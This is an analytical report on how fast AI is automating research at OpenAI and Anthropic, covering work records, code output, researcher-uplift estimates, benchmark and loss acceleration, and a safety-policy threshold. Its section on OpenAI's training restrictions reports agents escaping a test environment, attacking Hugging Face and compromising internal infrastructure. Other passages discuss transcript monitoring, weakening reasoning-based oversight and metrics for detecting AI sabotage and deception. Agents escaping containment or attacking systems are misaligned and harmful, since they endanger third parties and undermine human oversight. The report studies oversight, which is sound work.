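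METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. It had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey. In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the survey offered little support for this because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and a framing that made the replies hard to interpret. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a no.

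If METR had seen only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, run after Opus 4.6 was released, indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

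## Records of daily work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Work records avoid one weakness of surveys, because nobody has to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from their own records since June 2026, but the companies choose what to publish. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

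### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. The intern had to carry out well-defined tasks but did not have to decide what to study. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had met the goal by its own measurements. The automated researcher meant to follow would set its own research questions and need less supervision (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

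Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures only running time, though Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output. Eight hours spent on a failed approach therefore count as a full workday, and a day's work done in ten minutes counts as about a fiftieth of one.

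At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Kahn takes the gap to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are still hesitant. Some of the gap probably reflects different jobs, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

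OpenAI also used Epoch AI's six phases of research to sort the text its agents produced. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Planning would be a small share of the text even if AI did all of it, because a decision about which project to pursue may fit in a paragraph, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. The small share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that people do the planning.

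The records of interventions are better evidence that agents still depend on people. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

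The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's follow-up report in November, that agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Such differences between kinds of work make a gradual handover more likely, since agents would become good enough for different tasks at different times.

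Researchers also ask one another for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

### What growing compute could explain

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly. If a lab doubles the compute available to each researcher and experiments stay the same size, researchers can run twice as many without help from agents.

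More compute could also explain part of the rise in agents' running time and in spending on them. Both figures measure how much compute agents use, so both can rise when a lab gets more chips, even if each agent is no more useful than before.

Growing compute less easily explains the fall in requests for human support, because more experiments should have led to more requests. It probably also matters less for the success rates, although agents may do better when they can spend longer on a task. Success rates are hard to interpret mainly because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may choose harder ones as agents improve. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

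### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent by May of that year. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

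The amount of code each contributor at Anthropic merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2021–2024 level. Anthropic says this measure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

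Claude also became better at problems where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, succeeding at 76 per cent of them in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The success rate is less certain than the example because another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded and the mix of tasks changes over time.

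Anthropic published a broader figure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" about 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Leading corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI does most of a task from a general request and a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude investigated how staff did them and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each kind of task. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

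Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work in February. If the ratio of work it leads to work it doesn't lead kept growing at that rate, Claude's share would rise from half to 95 per cent in about five months, which would be abrupt.

But this measure can make change look more sudden than it is, because it counts a task only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work to that level. The remaining tasks may be much further from it. People still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads, so 26 per cent is not the share of human time that AI has replaced.

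### Review and the choice of problems

If engineers produce eight times as much code, reviewing it takes eight times as long, unless they review faster or less carefully. Suppose an engineer used to spend 16 hours a week writing code and four hours reviewing colleagues' code. If everyone's output rises eightfold, reviewing it just as quickly and carefully would take 32 hours a week. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

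Anthropic has automated part of its code review. An AI reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. When Anthropic tested it on the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, the reviewer found about a third of them. This is a real gain over the old procedure, which had let all of those bugs reach users.

Anthropic has a similar problem with supervising agents. IT之家 reports that the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person. A lab that works this way has to trust its automatic monitoring to choose the right transcripts for people to review.

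Choosing what to work on is also starting to limit research. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and plans than the company can pursue. Writing the code for an experiment takes little human time, but someone still has to decide whether the experiment is worth the compute. In Anthropic's own tests, models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already good.

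Anthropic argues that AI would keep speeding up research even if it never learned to choose problems well, because each person could direct more work. Amdahl's law also limits this speedup. If choosing problems and judging results used to take a tenth of a researcher's time, each researcher could direct at most ten times as many projects, and only if the lab had enough compute to run them all.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

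Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI helps with nothing else. The simplest production function is then

research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code therefore gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

This version assumes that researchers still spend half of their time on code. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, they would spend less time coding, and could write eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding far more productive. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour would be enough. Kwa calculated the uplift for several values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

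| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because a larger speedup per hour fits the data only if extra code is worth less. It is partly luck that these two effects nearly cancel, since they do so when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and the actual rise was close to that.

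The share of time that researchers used to spend on code matters much more. Kwa set it at half because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If the share was a third, Narayanan's figure for the part of software engineering that AI mainly speeds up, the simplest formula gives an uplift of exactly 2. If it was 70 per cent, the uplift is 4.3.

Kwa's final estimate is lower than 2.83 because AI probably speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, and the speedup for important code is the cube root of the speedup for unimportant code. Writing eight times as many lines then means writing unimportant code about 23 times as fast and important code 2.8 times as fast, which gives an uplift of about 2.5. Other plausible splits give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

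The forecasting models use a σ of 0 or about one third for tasks within AI research, but judging by the table, it is probably at least 0.5. At 0, researchers could at most double their code, because any more would be useless without more of the other work. Values below 0.5 would mean that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast and that researchers spend less than 17 per cent of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. The work that people still do may therefore hold research back less than in the forecasts. This conclusion depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly, and someone confident that σ is low could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write more code than is useful.

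### How far the estimate could fall

AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI, and the tasks with AI had about 1.8 times as many lines. The true ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing as before, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

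Wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the recent growth, though. Output per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. It then more than tripled in six months, and Kwa has the impression that the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones.

A more serious objection is that some of the code may have little value. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code that hardly matters. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have made them by hand, evidently because Anthropic did not think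 them worth four years of an engineer's time.

Such code still has some value. If a researcher spends an hour having AI build something that would take 25 hours by hand, the result is presumably worth at least an hour of work to that researcher. That minimum is a twenty-fifth of the value we would estimate by counting the hours needed to build it by hand. This reasoning fails if people build things because working with agents is fun, a possibility Kwa also raises.

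Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR think the estimate relies too heavily on one measure. Modest errors do add up. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is worth almost nothing, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the simplest formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. But if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the original uplift of 2.83 becomes 3.2. The code figures therefore make some uplift very likely, but they aren't precise enough to show whether it is closer to 1.6 or to 3.

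They are more useful for showing how quickly it rose. Applying the simplest formula to each quarter gives the following results.

| Quarter | Code per contributor (2021–2024 = 1) | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 8 | 2.8 |

Uplift minus 1, which grows exponentially in the forecasting models, doubled about every 3.6 months over this period. That is close to the fastest growth in those models, which would take a lab from half to 95 per cent automation in a little over a year. But most of the rise came in the first three months. At the second quarter's pace, each doubling would take about eight months, and going from half to 95 per cent automation would take nearly three years. Two quarters of data are too few to choose between these two rates.

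In April, before this growth had finished, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa expected that a doubling would require an uplift of about 3.5, which might come within a year or so. By November, METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

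### How quickly the labs have reorganised

Factories took decades to redesign their work around electric motors. Changes inside the labs have taken months.

| Change | Start | Latest figure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | A few per cent, February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | 15 months |
| Share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | 6 months |
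| Text that OpenAI's median researcher generates with AI | November 2025 | Over 50 times as much, June 2026 | 7 months |
| Agents' running time at OpenAI, per hour of human work | Under 1 hour, before June 2026 | 3.1 hours, mid-August 2026 | About 2½ months |

The third row comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Over the same seven months, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI increased their text output only 13-fold. Researchers therefore adopted agents faster than colleagues with access to the same tools.

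All four rows measure how much agents do, which can grow quickly even if people organise their work as before. There is less evidence about how work is being reorganised, but some of it resembles what happened at earlier firms. AT&T had to find new ways of billing customers once machines connected their calls, and Anthropic has had to find new ways of reviewing code. Its engineers now mostly direct agents and check their output, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. OpenAI's researchers now ask agents for help with problems they used to take to colleagues. An Anthropic employee regrets the same change there, calling each favour that people no longer ask "a lost bid for human collaboration".

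Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6 per cent of Codex users had used "skills", which are shareable sets of instructions that agents follow for complex work. Writing a skill is a small complementary investment, because it takes time that could have gone into ordinary work. More than a tenth of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses about 12 times as much agent time, measured by cost, as the median researcher. This gap resembles the one between early French cotton mills, where the best were far more productive than the worst because nobody yet knew how to organise a mill. But the OpenAI figure measures cost rather than productivity, and the heaviest users may be wasting much of their agent time.

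None of these changes is complete. Review is still a bottleneck at Anthropic, and people at OpenAI still step in during most long tasks. Over about a year and a half, staff at the two labs have moved from writing code to supervising agents that write it, but it is too early to say when they will stop supervising most of the work.

### How OpenAI restricted its own training

A lab can also slow the handover deliberately. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs the isolated environments where its models train, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

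For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The compute it used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Other research continued, and some of the paused work resumed under stronger controls. Until 6 August, OpenAI trained Astra, its most capable class of model, mostly to test the new safety and security measures.

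On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further, after early evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a category in OpenAI's safety framework. Researchers could run it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips running Astra's reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2 per cent, while the number running other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

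Of every 100 chips working on Astra, 59 stopped, and other models gained about 50. The percentages imply that those other models already had nearly 300 chips for every 100 of Astra's, so total chip use fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving experiments to models they could still use freely, and some of its staff said they did this.

Total training fell in July, when OpenAI closed a service that many kinds of training relied on. In August OpenAI restricted only one model, and most of the compute moved to other work. Restricting a single model may therefore do little to slow a lab's research as a whole, though the August figures cover only one week, and work on weaker models may be worth less to OpenAI than the work it replaced.

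Labs check for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, a method that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says is becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how much labs trust their monitoring, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on safety standards. But Pachocki also thinks the need to build defences is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

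Competition makes a long pause harder than a two-week one. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that one lab stopping alone would mainly change which lab was ahead. The July record shows that a lab will accept a short delay after a serious incident, but this is weak evidence of what it would do if the delay threatened its lead.

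Restrictions can also make a handover more abrupt once it resumes. While a lab waits for better monitoring, its agents may become capable of much more than it lets them do.

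## Whether AI models are now improving faster

Counts of code and agent hours measure how much labs use AI, but not how fast models improve. Two sets of figures from November 2026 track the pace of improvement. One compares the test scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and the other records how well OpenAI's models predict text. That pace changed about twofold in the first set and sevenfold in the second.

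### Comparing the pace before and after a date

A single benchmark is a poor measure of how fast AI models improve over several years, because models score close to zero on it at first and close to 100 per cent later.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | 99% | 50% |

Progress seems to slow down on the easy test, where a gain of 40 points is followed by one of 9, and to speed up on the hard test. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index puts many tests on one scale. It gives each test a difficulty and each model an ability, on the assumption that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises relative to difficulty. From model A to model B, the odds of success rise ninefold on the easy test and elevenfold on the hard one. From B to C, they rise elevenfold on the easy test and ninefold on the hard one. B is therefore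 halfway between A and C on the index's scale, and the pace of improvement has not changed.

To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one line to the index scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. The next table gives invented scores for a company that initially gains 14 points a year.

| Month | No change | Bend at month 18 | Jump after month 18 |
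|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 18 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 24 | 128 | 135 | 135 |
| 30 | 135 | 149 | 142 |
| 36 | 142 | 163 | 149 |

With a bend, the company gains 28 points a year from then on, twice its old pace. With a jump, one unusually good model adds 7 points and the old pace then resumes. The two scores are the same at month 24. A line through the jump column from month 18 to month 30 rises by 21 points a year, so an analyst with a year of new data could report a 1.5-fold acceleration when there was only a single jump.

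The result also depends on the reference period. If the company had been gaining 20 points a year before the bend, the same 28 points would be only a 1.4-fold acceleration.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building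 AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra describes the earlier period as the previous twelve months, which is shorter.

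METR's overall judgement is that AI models are now improving roughly twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest to train models on.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

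Studying one company does avoid a different error. When companies grow at different rates, their total can accelerate even though none of them does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth in frontier companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up more of the total.

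### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's main reasons for crediting AI. METR says that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

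Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Roughly, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI adds about 0.7 to the original pace of 1.

Kwa's estimates of researcher uplift from Anthropic's code give a rough check. Greenblatt's formula converts them as follows.

| Quarter | Researcher uplift, from code | Acceleration this would cause |
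|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| January to March 2026 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

On these figures, AI could explain only about a fifth of a 1.9-fold acceleration in late 2025, but more than half by the middle of 2026. That fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at the start. A 1.7-fold acceleration would need about a 3.7-fold uplift, which is plausible for the autumn if uplift kept rising. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a much larger uplift, about twelvefold.

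The same figures raise a problem for METR's account. If something other than AI caused most of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI causes most of it now, the first cause must have weakened at about the time AI's contribution grew, or the pace should have kept rising. That could have happened if, for instance, a new training method gave large gains at first and smaller ones later, but the published scores are not enough to confirm it.

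METR also ruled out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration more firmly than it ruled out compute for experiments, at least in what it could publish. It therefore did not settle Tadepalli's objection that extra compute for experiments could be part of the explanation.

However large this speedup is, people still direct the research, since Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously in July.

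### Whether Anthropic crossed its twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company intends to manage the risks of its models. The version in force since July 2026 includes the twofold threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which applies to capabilities overall. Cotra points out that Anthropic only has to expect to reach that pace for the threshold to be met, but AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

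In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

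METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, because the policy requires only that Anthropic expects a twofold pace and that AI is a plausible cause. On a stricter reading, Anthropic may not have met the threshold, because the interval around 1.9 extends well below 2, the part due to AI alone is nearer 1.7, and METR measured well-specified tasks while the policy refers to capabilities overall. The evidence suggests Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that a small change in the definition would change whether it qualifies.

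### How well OpenAI's models predict text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not trained on:

loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. These models have perplexities of 2 and 4, as if they were choosing at random among two and four tokens respectively.

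OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All the models were tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards, according to the extracts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

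*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before that date and has risen by about 17 per cent a year since. The steeper line covers less than a year, so it is based on only a few models.

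Nobody knows how much useful ability a given fall in loss brings, so a sevenfold faster fall does not show that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, though, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. With a steady increase in compute, the fall in loss should therefore have slowed, so its acceleration needs some explanation.

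### Why loss and benchmarks can disagree

Labs also improve a model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The index rose quickly in that period while loss hardly moved, but in 2026 loss could fall quickly while the index hardly moves.

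On 5 December, METR's staff proposed, as a hypothesis, another explanation for why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend but the Epoch index does not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A model that predicts each token less well could then make up for it by reasoning better.

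The measured rate of improvement also depends on the text used to test the models. Loss on OpenAI's code could fall quickly because newer models had trained on more code, or on more code like OpenAI's, without improving as much at other things.

Slow progress in the preceding years may also explain much of the steep fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before fixing the problem in early 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have put its backlog of ideas and unused compute into a few large training runs over the next five or six months.

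Catching up after a stall in pretraining could explain a large speedup even if researchers are no more productive than before. Suppose a lab makes no progress in pretraining for two years, then applies those two years of delayed improvements in six months, along with six months of new ones. It makes two and a half years of progress in half a year, which is five times its normal pace. The multiple is larger if the period used for comparison includes the stall.

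gw regards this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It fits the timing, and it predicts that the fall will slow once the backlog runs out. If AI is the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper. Pachocki expects a burst of advances in pretraining, with AI contributing to them, as early as 2027, so he does not seem to think that it has already happened. For now, OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining improved abruptly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI was responsible.

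### A new training method that arrived late

Anthropic's acceleration may also have a cause that affected other companies earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown 90 per cent faster since April 2024, almost exactly the increase METR later found at Anthropic. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that earlier acceleration. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

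nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that began in 2024, points out that the acceleration of that year came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. If reasoning caused the first acceleration and AI assistance the second, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up about twofold once. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

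This is the best alternative to METR's explanation because it accounts for the size of the change and its absence from OpenAI's scores at the time. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and with the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation requires a delay of about eight months before the new training had its full effect. It also does little to explain the redacted evidence that persuaded METR that AI was the main cause by October 2026.

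Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell general progress from progress on the kinds of task that labs train for. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in the one based on the WeirdML benchmark, where a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. If an acceleration appears mainly on the tasks labs have trained for most, it may overstate how much faster models are improving at the rest of research. Tuning to benchmarks is less likely to explain OpenAI's loss on a private set of code, since a lab gains little from training a model to predict that code.

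Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that self-sustaining progress is more likely whether AI or new training methods caused the acceleration. If AI caused it, better AI adds more to research labour than he had thought, and progress became roughly twice as fast without a shortage of compute cancelling the gain. This would rule out the strictest models of research, in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute. If new training methods caused it, a given amount of research produces more progress than he had thought.

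Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a limit later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### A jump or a bend

According to Anthropic, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a later model, was only about one point above the trend. If AI had been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should arguably have been further above it too.

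Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the jump and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model. Anthropic also said this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. Ryan Greenblatt suggested that larger or better pretraining had contributed.

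Later models weaken the case that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit that pattern, but that the internal models in METR's report do not. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. If there had been only one jump, the estimate should have fallen as new models were added, as it would in the invented table.

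The scores could have both jumped and started rising faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. Two of the internal models also seem to be other versions of models Anthropic had released, and differ from them by less than two points, so they are weaker evidence of a new trend than entirely separate models would be.

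The scores favour a bend in the trend, with or without a jump in the spring, and suggest a new pace 1.6 to 1.9 times the old one. That is below or roughly at the twofold acceleration where the range between gradual and abrupt begins. The bend came quickly, within a few months of October 2025, but this does not show how soon another will come. If a new training method raised the pace once, later scores would follow a straight line. If AI helps researchers more with each new model, the line would curve upwards, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of such compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's scores since the bend look roughly straight, but there are so few of them, and they are so noisy, that they could hide a curve.

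## Indicators that would show how fast automation is proceeding

Benchmark scores show a change of pace only after a lab has trained several new models, which is late if AI takes over all of the lab's research in less than a year. Records of how labs use their money, time and computing power could show the change as it happens. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, which cover how much of AI R&D is automated, how fast models improve and how well people oversee the work. They worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap widens if agents write twice as much code of the same quality and reviewers have no extra time.

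| Group | Where the data comes from | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests of AI systems | Scores on research tasks; AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams; how often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for deception and similar misbehaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| Survey | Questions to staff | Reported AI use and productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
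| Operational | Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work and when people find them; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | Accounts, staff records and policies | Number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how compute is divided between uses; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

The metrics are more useful together than alone. For example, AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if people were also finding more defects in its work.

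### Money, computers and staff

The capital share of research spending is the easiest of these metrics to calculate, because every lab has the figures in its accounts:

capital share = spending on compute for R&D / all spending on R&D

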